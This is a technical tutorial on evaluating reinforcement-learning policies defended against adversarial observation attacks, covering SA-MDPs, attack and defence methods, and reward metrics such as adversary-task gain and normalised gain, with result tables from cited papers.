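# Evaluating Defended Reinforcement-Learning Policies: Clean Reward, Adversary-Task Reward and Fair Comparison with Naive Agents

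## Policies, observation attacks and defences

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The policy acts on observations, which can be wrong because a sensor drifts, a GPS reading is off by some metres, or someone deliberately alters the signal. Research on adversarial attacks concentrates on deliberate tampering, partly for security and partly because an adversary who always picks the worst permitted error does at least as much damage as ordinary noise of the same size.

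Researchers have proposed many ways to harden a policy against such tampering. An evaluator tests a method by comparing a defended agent, whose training included some measure against an adversary, with a naive agent, trained without one. A small formal model defines the comparison and the quantities in it.

### Decision processes and a gridworld

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the path that led there. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

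r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one. Training optimises the policy for a high expected discounted return. Published tables usually give the episode reward instead, which is the undiscounted sum of rewards over one run.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) give an example small enough to follow by hand. An agent moves about a grid. Reaching the target gives a reward of +1 and ends the game, while stepping on a trap gives a reward of -1 and the game continues. The researchers computed the agent's policy exactly, with one table entry per cell, so there is no neural network and no approximation error. Without an attack, the agent walks to the target.

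An adversary can shift each observation by one cell up, down, left or right. The agent then makes the move that would be right in the neighbouring cell, and beside a trap that move can take it into the trap. The worst adversary for this policy repeatedly drives the agent into a trap, and the agent never reaches the target. Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward as minus infinity. This must be an undiscounted sum, because at γ = 0.9 a loss of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the discounted return cannot fall below −10.

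The example separates a neural network's sensitivity to small input changes from a policy's reliance on true observations, two weaknesses that look alike from outside. The policy here uses no neural network, so a better network would not solve the problem. The policy is optimal when observations are true, and it fails because they are false.

### A false state in place of the true one

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formal version of this set-up, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP an adversary ν and, for every state s, a set B(s) of false states that the adversary may show the agent. At each step, the adversary picks a false state ŝ from B(s), and the agent sees ŝ and draws its action from π(· | ŝ). The environment then returns the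 reward and moves on from the true state s. For example, a false GPS reading does not change a car's position, but the car steers as if it were somewhere else.

Agent and adversary together behave like a single policy acting on the true state. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, write this composite policy as

(π∘ν)(a | s) = Σ ν(ŝ | s) · π(a | ŝ),

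where the sum runs over the false states ŝ. Suppose an agent driving a car brakes with probability 0.9 when it observes a gap of 20 metres to the car in front, 0.4 at 22 metres and 0.2 at 24. The true gap is 20 metres, and the adversary shows 22 half the time and 24 the other half. The composite policy then brakes with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, treat every attack on observations as changing the agent's policy into another one. The adversary can produce only policies built from the agent's own responses to the observations in B(s). If the agent brakes at every observation in B(s), no adversary can make it accelerate at s. How much an adversary can achieve therefore depends on the agent as well as on the size of B(s).

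For continuous observations B(s) is nearly always an epsilon ball:

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The norm here is the largest change in any one coordinate, so the adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε at every time step. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the units of the observations. On the simulated walking tasks described below, Zhang and colleagues (in both papers) scale the observations first and use budgets such as 0.075 for one task and 0.05 for another. On video games, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the 2020 paper uses 1/255, which is a single step of brightness. Yamabe and colleagues use 0.3 on standardised observations, so each coordinate can shift by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They take the scaling from the attacked agent's own training, so the same ε can stand for different physical distances in two different agents.

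If the agent's policy in an SA-MDP is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are false states, so standard reinforcement learning can train an attacker. If the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a problem with hidden states, where memory helps. For the gridworld, Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with eight internal memory states that comes close to a perfect score under the same adversary. The result holds only for that adversary. A new one optimised against this policy might do better, and much of the difficulty of testing defences comes from determining whether it would.

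The 2020 paper also shows that there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state under its own worst adversary, because a gain in one state sometimes requires a loss in another. The proof uses a toy environment with three states. The policy that is optimal without attack earns nothing once the adversary shows it the wrong states, while a policy that acts at random in every state still earns some reward. The random policy is immune because its actions do not depend on what it observes. Immunity of this kind is easy to achieve, and a high degree of it is little indication of how well an agent performs its task.

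### What the adversary is after

Yamabe and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose agent earns reward for arriving quickly and safely and receives a large penalty for an accident. In a reward-minimising attack, the adversary wants to lower that reward as far as possible, so it tries to cause an accident somewhere along the route. In what they call a behaviour-targeted attack, the adversary wants the car to do something specific, such as drive to a certain shop or slow down at one particular crossing to create congestion there. If the adversary succeeds in slowing the car, the car may still arrive safely and lose very little of its own reward.

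In the notation above, a reward-minimising adversary chooses ν to make the expected return of π∘ν as small as possible. A behaviour-targeted adversary has a target policy in mind and chooses ν to bring π∘ν as near to it as the budget allows; or it has a reward function of its own, R_tgt, and maximises the return under that. Setting R_tgt = −R gives back the reward-minimising attack, so formally the one is a special case of the other. For a defender the difference is large all the same. The defender knows R and can train against its loss, but has no way of knowing R_tgt in advance. (There are also attacks that lure the agent to a chosen end state without prescribing the route. Yamabe and colleagues leave these aside.)

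*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), describes several threats to an agent besides attacks on its observations. An attacker can alter the action between the agent's choice and its execution. Changes in the environment's dynamics, such as a different mass or friction, can make a learned policy fail. An attacker who corrupts the rewards during training can get the agent to learn a bad policy. In a game with several players, an attacker who controls an opponent can confuse the agent by moving in odd ways. The evaluation methods below are for attacks on observations at test time, when the policy no longer changes.

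### The defences that recur

Adversarial training exposes the agent to attacks during training. Early versions borrowed fairly weak attacks from image classification, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that this often made training unstable or brought no reliable gain. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 paper, uses a stronger adversary. It alternates between training the adversary to lower the reward of a fixed agent and training the agent against the fixed adversary.

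PA-ATLA keeps the alternation but replaces the attacker with PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues designed. A learned "director" proposes a direction in which to push the agent's choice of action. An "actor" then computes, without reinforcement learning, the false observation within the budget that pushes the choice furthest in that direction. The director generally has a smaller learning problem than an attacker that must choose the false observation itself, which is an advantage when observations are images.

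Policy smoothing does not train the agent against an opponent. For each state the agent visits in training, SA-PPO, also from the 2020 paper, estimates which false observation within B(s) would change the agent's action distribution most, and adds the size of that change to the training loss. The agent learns to respond similarly to similar observations.

The justification for the penalty is a bound. The value an agent loses to the worst adversary, in its worst state, is at most

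α · max D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

Here D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and the first maximum runs over all states s and all false states ŝ in B(s). The bound is smaller for policies whose action distributions change less under false observations, but it is very loose. At γ = 0.99 the factor α is 19,802 times the largest reward, whereas no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if D_TV stays below about 0.01 for every permitted false observation. Experiments are needed to determine whether a smoothed agent withstands an attack at ordinary budgets.

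Smoothing alone also doesn't account for how much harm a small change of action can do. Two agents may be equally smooth, but if one takes a route home that passes right beside a bomb, a very small change of action is enough to cause disaster. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to motivate WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning). WocaR works out which actions an adversary could provoke in each state, estimates the return if the worst of these happened at every step, and trains the agent to keep that estimate high, without training an attacker. It adds a smoothing penalty that is weighted most heavily in states where a wrong action would do the most harm. Yamabe and colleagues list the method as "partial smoothing" and describe the penalty as covering a subset of states, but Liang and colleagues' formula includes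 every sampled state, with unequal weights, so "uneven" would be the better word.

*Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) presents RAD (regret-based adversarial defence), which is based on regret, the agent's value without an attack minus its value under attack. Minimising the largest possible regret directly is intractable, so RAD minimises a substitute. At each step, it takes the gap between the reward if the observation is true and the lowest reward if the true state is some neighbour of it, and it adds these gaps up over time. An agent that earns nothing in either case has no regret, so minimising regret alone does not ensure a useful policy. One version of RAD therefore weighs regret against ordinary value.

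TDRT (time-discounted robust training) is, according to Yamabe and colleagues, the first defence made specifically for behaviour-targeted attacks. It uses the smoothing penalty of SA-PPO but multiplies it by γᵗ at time step t, so with γ = 0.99 the penalty at step 100 has about 37 per cent of its initial weight. The reason is again a bound, this time on what the adversary can gain under any reward function with an upper limit, and the early steps of a run count most in that bound. Because the policy does not receive the time as an input, in practice the penalty constrains it most in states the agent tends to meet early and less in those it meets late.

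Of these methods, only the two plain smoothing penalties, in SA-PPO and TDRT, make no use of the agent's own reward. ATLA, PA-ATLA, RAD and the worst-case part of WocaR all measure harm by that reward. This is at least a reason to expect them to do worse against an adversary whose goal is something other than reducing the agent's reward.

### Training algorithm and test environments

All of these defences have a version based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the training algorithm used in most of the comparisons. PPO runs the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and clips each update so that moving the new policy far from the old one brings no gain. In most of these comparisons, the naive agent is therefore trained with plain PPO.

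The most common test environments come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, the agent learns to move a simulated body with one or more legs forward. It observes the body's posture and motion as a list of 11 numbers in Hopper, 17 in Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 in Ant. Some papers add Atari video games, where the observation is an image, and Belaire and colleagues also test on simulated highway driving.

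Meta-World is a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. It suits behaviour-targeted attacks because many of its tasks have an opposite. Yamabe and colleagues use five such pairs, including closing and opening a window, closing and opening a drawer, and locking and unlocking a door. The agent learns one task of a pair, and the adversary tries to make it perform the other. The reward function for opening a window is not the negative of the one for closing it, so an attack can stop the arm from closing the window without making the arm open it.

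## The five rewards a report needs

When an adversary steers a window-closing robot arm towards opening the window, an evaluator can score the arm's movements with two reward functions, one for closing and one for opening. Runs without the attack provide further rewards to report. Published comparisons often omit some of these rewards, which limits what a reader can conclude about a defence.

R is the agent's own reward function, R_adv is the adversary's (R_tgt in the previous section), and J(π, R) is the expected discounted return of a policy π under R. The tables discussed below give the average episode reward over 50 episodes as an estimate of J.

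The evaluation involves three policies: the agent alone (π), the agent under attack (the composite policy π∘ν), and a policy trained directly on the adversary's task (π_tgt). Scoring each policy with two reward functions gives six rewards, and a report needs five of them.

| Name | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reward | J(π, R) | Own task, no attack |
| Attacked reward | J(π∘ν, R) | Own task, under attack |
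| Unattacked adversary-task reward (the floor) | J(π, R_adv) | Adversary's task, no attack |
| Adversary-task reward | J(π∘ν, R_adv) | Adversary's task, under attack |
| Target reward (the reference ceiling) | J(π_tgt, R_adv) | Adversary's task, by a policy trained for it |

The remaining combination, J(π_tgt, R), is the reward that a policy that does what the adversary wants earns on the agent's own task. Reporting it is optional but takes little extra work, because the evaluator needs π_tgt anyway. If it is about as high as the clean reward, the attacked reward may not drop noticeably even when the adversary succeeds completely.

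### What goes wrong without each of them

Clean reward measures how well the agent performs its task. If a report omits it, a policy that ignores its observations looks like a perfect defence.

Attacked reward shows how much the attack harms the agent's owner. Without it, a reader may learn that the adversary achieved its goal but not whether the owner lost anything. Recent work still uses this traditional measure. For example, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the attacker's aim as minimising the agent's cumulative reward.

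A report needs adversary-task reward because attacked reward may not measure the harm that matters. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attacker who minimises the robot's return leads it away from the coins. Another attacker might steer it into the bomb, which is much worse, but the robot may collect the same number of coins in both cases.

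The idea of a separate reward for the adversary is older than most of the defences. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) attacked agents that play the video game Pong. The agent earns +1 when the ball leaves the screen on the opponent's side and −1 when it leaves on its own. The adversary earns +1 when the ball hits the middle fifth of the opponent's line, and nothing otherwise. A shot that beats the opponent through the middle earns both rewards, so an agent could achieve the adversary's goal and still win.

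Other attacks cause harm that is measured by a separate safety cost. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among its comparison attacks one that maximises the agent's predicted safety cost and another that maximises its predicted reward. If the second attack succeeds, the agent's own return goes up. An evaluator can treat the safety cost as R_adv and apply the same five definitions.

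The floor separates what the adversary caused from what the agent would have done anyway. Many reward functions give partial credit, so an agent can collect some of the adversary's reward by moving in roughly the right place. Yamabe and colleagues do not report the floor in their Meta-World results, and the nearest substitute is the return under random noise. One of their SA-PPO agents was trained to close a faucet, and the adversary's task is to make it open the faucet. The agent earns 1,763 on the adversary's task under the best attack and 1,582 under random noise, so the attack probably did not cause most of the 1,763.

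Finally, the target reward provides a scale. A reader can tell that a return of 482 for closing a window is small only by comparing it with the 4,543 that a policy trained to close the window earns.

### Loss and gain

Two differences summarise what an attack did:

own-task loss = J(π, R) − J(π∘ν, R)

adversary's gain = J(π∘ν, R_adv) − J(π, R_adv).

With these signs, a positive number is bad for the defender in both cases. Belaire and colleagues call the own-task loss regret, but they define it from any observed state onwards, while an evaluation normally starts at the beginning of an episode.

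Each difference compares two rewards of the same agent. The defended and naive agents are different policies, each with its own clean reward and floor, so an evaluator cannot measure the floor on the naive agent and subtract it from both agents' rewards.

In a reward-minimising attack, R_adv = −R, and

J(π∘ν, −R) − J(π, −R) = J(π, R) − J(π∘ν, R).

The adversary's gain then equals the own-task loss, so one number is enough for both. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes this as the usual case in work on trained attackers, but adds that the attacker's reward could be anything else. For any other R_adv, the loss need not equal the gain or even have the same sign.

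However, a negative own-task loss does not prove that an attack was behaviour-targeted. The SA-PPO agent that Zhang and colleagues tested on Ant earned 4,292 without an attack and 4,986 under random noise. An agent under attack is still a policy acting in the same environment, so its expected return cannot exceed that of the best policy for R. If an attack or random noise raises an agent's expected return, the agent was already suboptimal for R.

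A difference between two rewards also doesn't show how high they were. In a reward-minimising test on HalfCheetah, Yamabe and colleagues found that the SA-PPO agent's reward fell from 2,963 to 2,826, a loss of 137, while the TDRT agent's fell from 3,577 to 2,981, a loss of 596. TDRT lost more than four times as much but still earned more under attack. Similarly, if an agent already does most of what the adversary wants, the adversary can gain little by attacking, so the agent looks robust. A report should therefore give both differences alongside the rewards used to calculate them.

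### The gain in the defender's objective

Yamabe and colleagues build the adversary's gain into their statement of what a defender should aim for. In the notation used here, the defender looks for the policy π that minimises

−J(π, R) + λ · [ max J(π∘ν, R_adv) − J(π, R_adv) ],

where the maximum runs over all permitted adversaries ν. The first term rewards good performance without an attack. The bracket is the gain of the worst adversary, and λ sets how much it counts.

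Setting R_adv = −R turns the bracket into J(π, R) − min J(π∘ν, R), the largest own-task loss that any permitted adversary can cause. Collecting terms, the defender then minimises

−(1 − λ) · J(π, R) − λ · min J(π∘ν, R).

For λ between 0 and 1, this amounts to maximising a weighted average of the clean reward and the worst attacked reward. At λ = 1, the clean reward drops out. Above 1, the penalty on the difference between the two rewards is so heavy that the clean reward's weight becomes negative, and of two policies with the same worst attacked reward, the one with the lower clean reward scores higher.

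A defender who does not know R_adv cannot train on the general objective, but evaluators choose the adversary's task themselves, so they can measure the gain. The Meta-World comparison of defences, however, reports adversary-task reward with no floor to subtract. Its results rank the agents by return on the adversary's task but do not measure the gain, which is what the bound behind TDRT limits.

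### Normalised gain

A gain of 500 can be large on one task and trivial on another. Dividing by the distance between the floor and the ceiling puts tasks on a common scale:

normalised gain = (adversary-task reward − floor) / (target reward − floor).

A value of 0 means that the attack achieved nothing, and 1 means that the agent performs the adversary's task as well as the reference policy. A negative value means that the attack made the agent worse at the adversary's task.

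The ratio does not depend on the units of R_adv. If all episodes have the same length, multiplying the adversary's reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to every step, changes the three returns but leaves the normalised gain as it was. This is more than a convenience when nobody has written R_adv down. In RAT, people compare short segments of behaviour, and Bai and colleagues fit a reward function r̂ to their choices with the formula

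P(σ⁰ preferred to σ¹) = exp(Σr̂ over σ⁰) / [exp(Σr̂ over σ⁰) + exp(Σr̂ over σ¹)],

where σ⁰ and σ¹ are two segments with the same number of steps. Adding a constant to r̂ at every step multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the predicted preferences stay the same. A reward learned in this way has no natural zero, and a raw return under it means little until one knows the floor and the ceiling. RAT also trains a policy on the learned reward as a model for its attacker to imitate, and an evaluator can use that policy as π_tgt.

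The normalised gain can exceed 1. It could not if π_tgt were the best possible policy for R_adv, because π∘ν is itself a policy, and Yamabe and colleagues accordingly call the target reward an upper bound. But a trained reference policy is rarely optimal, and a capable attacker can find behaviour that earns more. An attack that only imitates the reference policy can also exceed its reward. Yamabe and colleagues' behaviour imitation attack (BIA) learns from recorded demonstrations of the target policy. When they gave it demonstrations from a mediocre drawer-closing policy that earned 3,480, the agent under attack earned 4,252. Sampling error can also push an estimate above 1, and when the floor is close to the ceiling, small errors in either can change the ratio a lot. It is therefore better not to cap values at 1, and to report the three rewards next to the ratio.

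### Agents that an attack speeds up

One experiment by Yamabe and colleagues shows how far an own-task measure can mislead. They imagine a self-driving car whose owner could have trained it to drive faster but keeps it at a moderate speed for safety, while an adversary wants it to go fast. To model this, they used three MuJoCo tasks whose reward increases as the simulated body moves forward, and deliberately kept the agents below full performance. The adversary's target policy was well trained on the same task.

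Here R_adv equals R, so the clean reward is also the floor and the attacked reward is also the adversary-task reward. Published numbers are therefore enough to calculate the gain. The table below uses the best of three attacks on each agent, at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The last two columns are recalculations.

| Task | Agent | Clean reward (floor) | Under best attack | Target reward | Gain | Normalised gain |
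|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Naive | 3,027 | 4,681 | 4,574 | 1,654 | 1.07 |
| Ant | TDRT | 2,944 | 3,425 | 4,574 | 481 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | Naive | 2,178 | 4,023 | 3,688 | 1,845 | 1.22 |
| HalfCheetah | TDRT | 1,970 | 2,606 | 3,688 | 636 | 0.37 |
| Hopper | Naive | 1,405 | 3,198 | 3,513 | 1,793 | 0.85 |
| Hopper | TDRT | 1,310 | 2,190 | 3,513 | 880 | 0.40 |

On Ant, the attack raises the naive agent's return by 55 per cent. An evaluator who measures only own-task return would record an own-task loss of −1,654 and conclude that the attack helped the agent. The evaluator would also wrongly rank the naive agent above the defended one, because the naive agent earns 4,681 under attack and the defended one 3,425. Measured by the adversary's gain, TDRT prevents about 71 per cent of the attack's effect.

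Comparing the returns under attack directly ignores the floor and makes the defence look much weaker than it was, because 3,425 is only 27 per cent below 4,681. When Yamabe and colleagues plot results for several budgets, they divide the return under attack by the target reward without subtracting the floor. On that scale the TDRT agent scores 0.75 on Ant under the best attack, but it would score 0.64 with no attack.

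The third attack, targeted PGD, computes each false observation separately to bring the agent's next action close to the target policy's. Against the TDRT agent on Ant, it led to a return of 2,763, below the clean 2,944. Its normalised gain is −0.11 because the adversary wanted a faster agent and the attack slowed it down. On an own-task measure, this failed attack would be the only one of the three counted as doing any damage.

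For Ant and HalfCheetah, the strongest attack on the naive agent was a learned adversary that received the agent's own reward. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that such an adversary does not alter the observations when the agent is already moving well, whereas BIA keeps altering them to match the target policy and disrupts the agent's gait. This explanation is plausible but does not fit the naive Hopper agent, on which BIA did slightly better (3,198 against 3,056).

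The own-task measure fails here only because R is the wrong reward function for an owner who wants moderate speed. With a function that falls when the agent goes too fast, the attack would register as a loss, and an evaluator who has such a function should use it. Often, though, the only function available is the simulator's, and nobody has written down everything the owner cares about. Measuring the adversary's gain then helps, but only against adversaries whose aims the evaluator has thought of.

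### One name for two quantities

Papers use "attack reward" for two different quantities. In the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, it is the agent's return on its own task under attack, so high values are good for the defender and the "best" attack reward, meaning best for the attacker, is the lowest. Yamabe and colleagues mostly use the term for the return on the adversary's task, so low values are good for the defender and the "best" attack reward is the highest.

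The paper changes what it means by "best attack reward" when it compares TDRT with SA-PPO on MuJoCo and on MiniGrid, a set of small maze tasks. It switches to a reward-minimising adversary, and the term now means the agent's return on its own task. The column heading correctly marks high values as good with an upward arrow, but the caption wrongly describes lower values as better. On Ant, the naive agent has a best attack reward of 850, SA-PPO 3,318 and TDRT 3,206. If lower were better, the undefended agent would be the most robust of the three, and the same would hold for every task in both tables.

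| Where the term appears | What "attack reward" measures | Good for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | Own task | High |
| Yamabe and colleagues, Meta-World | Adversary's task | Low |
| Yamabe and colleagues, moderate-speed agents | Both, since R_adv = R | Low |
| Yamabe and colleagues, reward-minimising tests | Own task | High |

Before comparing two such numbers, a reader should check which reward function produced each. A quick way is to look at the naive agent's row, since a naive agent normally does worse under attack than a defended one.

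### Success rates

Return is a sum of partial credits, so it doesn't show whether the agent finished the task. Meta-World flags whether each episode succeeded, and Yamabe and colleagues use this flag to calculate an attack success rate, the fraction of 50 episodes in which the agent completed the adversary's task. They report that success rates follow the same trend as returns. This is mostly true, but the naive agent on the drawer-opening task is an exception. The best attack brings its return to about a third of the target reward, but no episode succeeds under any attack.

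A success rate needs a baseline, just as a return does. In the reverse task, random noise led a naive agent to close the drawer in 22 per cent of episodes, so an attack should be credited only with success above the rate without an attack. An evaluator can also record success on the agent's own task in the same episodes, to distinguish an arm that fails to close the window from one that opens it. An average return can hide this difference.

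The walking tasks have no natural finishing point, so a success rate requires a threshold, such as a speed that the agent must not exceed. The evaluator should fix the threshold before running the attacks, since one chosen afterwards could be set to make almost any defence look successful. Even with a well-chosen threshold, the success rate doesn't show how close the agent came to it. An attack that brings the agent to just under the limit in every episode has a success rate of zero, and only the return shows how much the attack changed the agent's behaviour.

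## Measuring the agent's own task under attack

Clean reward depends only on the agent and its environment, so running more episodes gives a better estimate of it. Attacked reward also depends on the attack. An evaluator who wants to know how badly an agent could do needs its worst-case reward,

J_worst(π, ε) = min J(π∘ν, R),

where the minimum runs over all adversaries ν within the perturbation budget ε. Nobody can try them all. Any single adversary gives a return at or above the minimum, so, sampling error aside, attacked reward is only an upper bound on worst-case reward. The lowest result from a hundred adversaries is still an upper bound, though probably a tighter one. A high attacked reward may mean that the agent is robust or that the attack was poor.

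Comparing two agents is harder still, because their bounds may be loose by different amounts. If the attacks find the naive agent's weakness but miss the defended agent's, the defence looks better than it is.

### The adversary's decision problem

Against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an MDP of its own, whose actions are the false states ŝ. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues construct it by merging the agent with its environment. The states stay the same, and the next state follows the distribution

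p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the agent's actions a. The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Showing a state outside B(s) brings a large penalty, so an optimal adversary never does it.

Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.9 when it observes a gap of 20 metres and 0.2 when it observes 24. At a true gap of 20 metres, braking gives a reward of 1 and failing to brake gives a reward of −10. If the adversary shows the true gap, the car's expected reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the adversary's is 0.1. If the adversary shows 24 metres, the car's expected reward is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.8, so the adversary's is 7.8.

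Because this is an ordinary MDP with a finite set of states, some optimal adversary needs neither memory nor randomness. The agent's value V under that adversary satisfies

V(s) = min Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the minimum runs over the false states ŝ in B(s). Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the exact worst-case value. This works for a gridworld. For a walking robot with continuous observations, the evaluator has to train a neural network as the adversary, and training may stop at a mediocre attack. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore put the word "optimal" in quotation marks when they name their learned adversary.

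The reduction assumes that the agent acts only on its present observation. If the agent has a memory, the adversary's state must include the contents of that memory. Some agents in the 2021 experiments use an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, and Zhang and colleagues attacked those agents with an adversary that also used an LSTM.

### Attacks from weak to strong

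The attacks in common use differ in what they optimise and in what the attacker must have access to.

| Attack | What it optimises | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing | Observations |
| Critic attack | Low value of the next action, according to the agent's own critic | Policy network and critic |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | Change in the agent's action distribution | Policy network |
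| Snooping | The same change, on an imitation of the policy | Recorded observations and actions |
| Robust Sarsa | Low value of the next action, according to a critic the attacker trains | Policy network, runs with rewards |
| Learned adversary | Low return over the whole episode | Runs with rewards |
| PA-AD | Low return over the whole episode | Policy network, runs with rewards |

The critic attack uses a critic, a network that estimates future return, in this case the return Q(s, a) after action a in state s. It starts from the true observation s and repeatedly moves the false observation ŝ a small step in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)), staying within B(s). If the critic is inaccurate, the direction is wrong. The attack has a further problem with PPO, whose critic V(s) rates states instead of actions. Searching for a false observation with a low V(ŝ) finds a state that would be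 bad if it were real, but showing it to the agent may not provoke a bad action.

MAD needs no critic. For the policies used on the walking tasks, which add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to a mean action μ, it maximises

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)).

The MAD formula contains no reward, so a large but harmless change of action counts as a successful attack. SA-PPO penalises the same expression during training, apart from a constant factor. Testing SA-PPO with MAD alone therefore measures how well training reduced that penalty.

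Robust Sarsa repairs the critic attack by training a new critic on runs of the finished policy. Its loss has two parts:

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first part fits Q to the rewards that follow each action. The second takes the maximum over actions â close to a and penalises the critic if its estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, which would misdirect the attack.

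All of these methods choose each false observation for its effect on the next action. Robust Sarsa estimates long-term return, but from runs without an attack, so it values each action as if the attack will stop after one step. A learned adversary can plan ahead, and may do no damage for many steps while it leads the agent to a state where one wrong action is disastrous.

To train a learned adversary, the evaluator uses a network to change each observation, clips the result to B(s), runs the agent on it, and updates the network with the negated reward. This works on a black-box agent. PA-AD has the same objective, but its "actor" needs the policy network to compute the false observation. With perfect optimisation both would find a worst-case adversary, so any differences in practice come from how well each one trains.

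### What six attacks found in 2021

Zhang and colleagues trained 28 agents, using seven methods on four walking tasks, and attacked them with every attack in the table above except PA-AD, which did not exist yet. For Robust Sarsa, they trained 30 critics per agent with different settings. For the learned adversary, they varied learning rates and other training parameters, which gave 100 to 200 adversaries per agent. They ran 50 episodes per attack and reported the lowest average reward from any attack as the agent's attacked reward. Taking the lowest of many noisy averages makes this figure somewhat too low by chance. The table shows five of the agents.

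| Agent | Clean | Random | Critic | MAD | Snooping | Robust Sarsa | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, naive | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper, trained against critic attack | 2,755 | 2,265 | 2,681 | 1,395 | 1,349 | 1,219 | 291 |
| Ant, naive | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,805 | 4,662 | 4,079 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
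| HalfCheetah, ATLA | 5,417 | 5,388 | 5,134 | 4,623 | 4,167 | 2,170 | 2,709 |

The second row shows most clearly why a defence should not be tested only with the attack used to train it. Under the critic attack, this agent keeps 2,681 of its 2,755 points, while the naive agent falls to 1,464. Under the learned adversary, the defended agent earns 291, less than half of what the naive agent earns. An evaluator who used only the critic attack would have reported a nearly perfect defence and missed that the agent's lowest reward was worse than the naive agent's.

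The same pattern appears on the other tasks. On all four, random noise did more damage to the agent trained against the critic attack than the critic attack did. On Walker2d and Ant, the published figures under the critic attack match the clean figures exactly, including the standard deviation. This match is not evidence of robustness, because either the attack did not change the agent's behaviour at all or someone copied a number into the wrong cell.

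How vulnerable the naive Ant agent appears depends almost entirely on the attack. Random noise reduces its reward by 7 per cent, Robust Sarsa brings it close to a standstill, and the learned adversary makes it walk backwards, which gives a negative reward.

Robust Sarsa did more damage than the learned adversary to five of the 28 agents, and four of those five had trained against a learned adversary. The HalfCheetah agent in the last row is one of them. This suggests that ATLA protects best against the kind of attack it trains with, so a test of any defence should include attacks not used in its training.

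### Attacked reward above clean reward

The SA-PPO agent on Ant earns more reward under random noise, the critic attack and MAD than it does without an attack. The gain under random noise is 694, about eight times its standard error with 50 episodes per condition, so chance does not explain it.

An adversary can always show the true observation, since s belongs to B(s). The worst-case reward therefore cannot exceed the clean reward, and an attack that raises the agent's expected reward cannot be the worst one. In the same row, the learned adversary is a stronger attack, reducing the agent's reward to 2,511. When every attack leaves an agent's reward at or above the clean level, the evaluator has reason to look for stronger attacks before reporting that the agent is immune.

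*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same thing on several video games and attributes it to a weakness of the attack. The attack, untargeted projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the observation in small steps until the agent picks a different action, which may be a better one.

### A new adversary for every agent

Sun and colleagues applied PA-AD to the strongest defended agents from the 2021 study at the same budgets. The ATLA agents here also have an LSTM and a smoothing penalty.

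| Task | Agent | Lowest reward in 2021 | Reward under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,239 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 4,806 | 2,576 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 3,765 | 220 |

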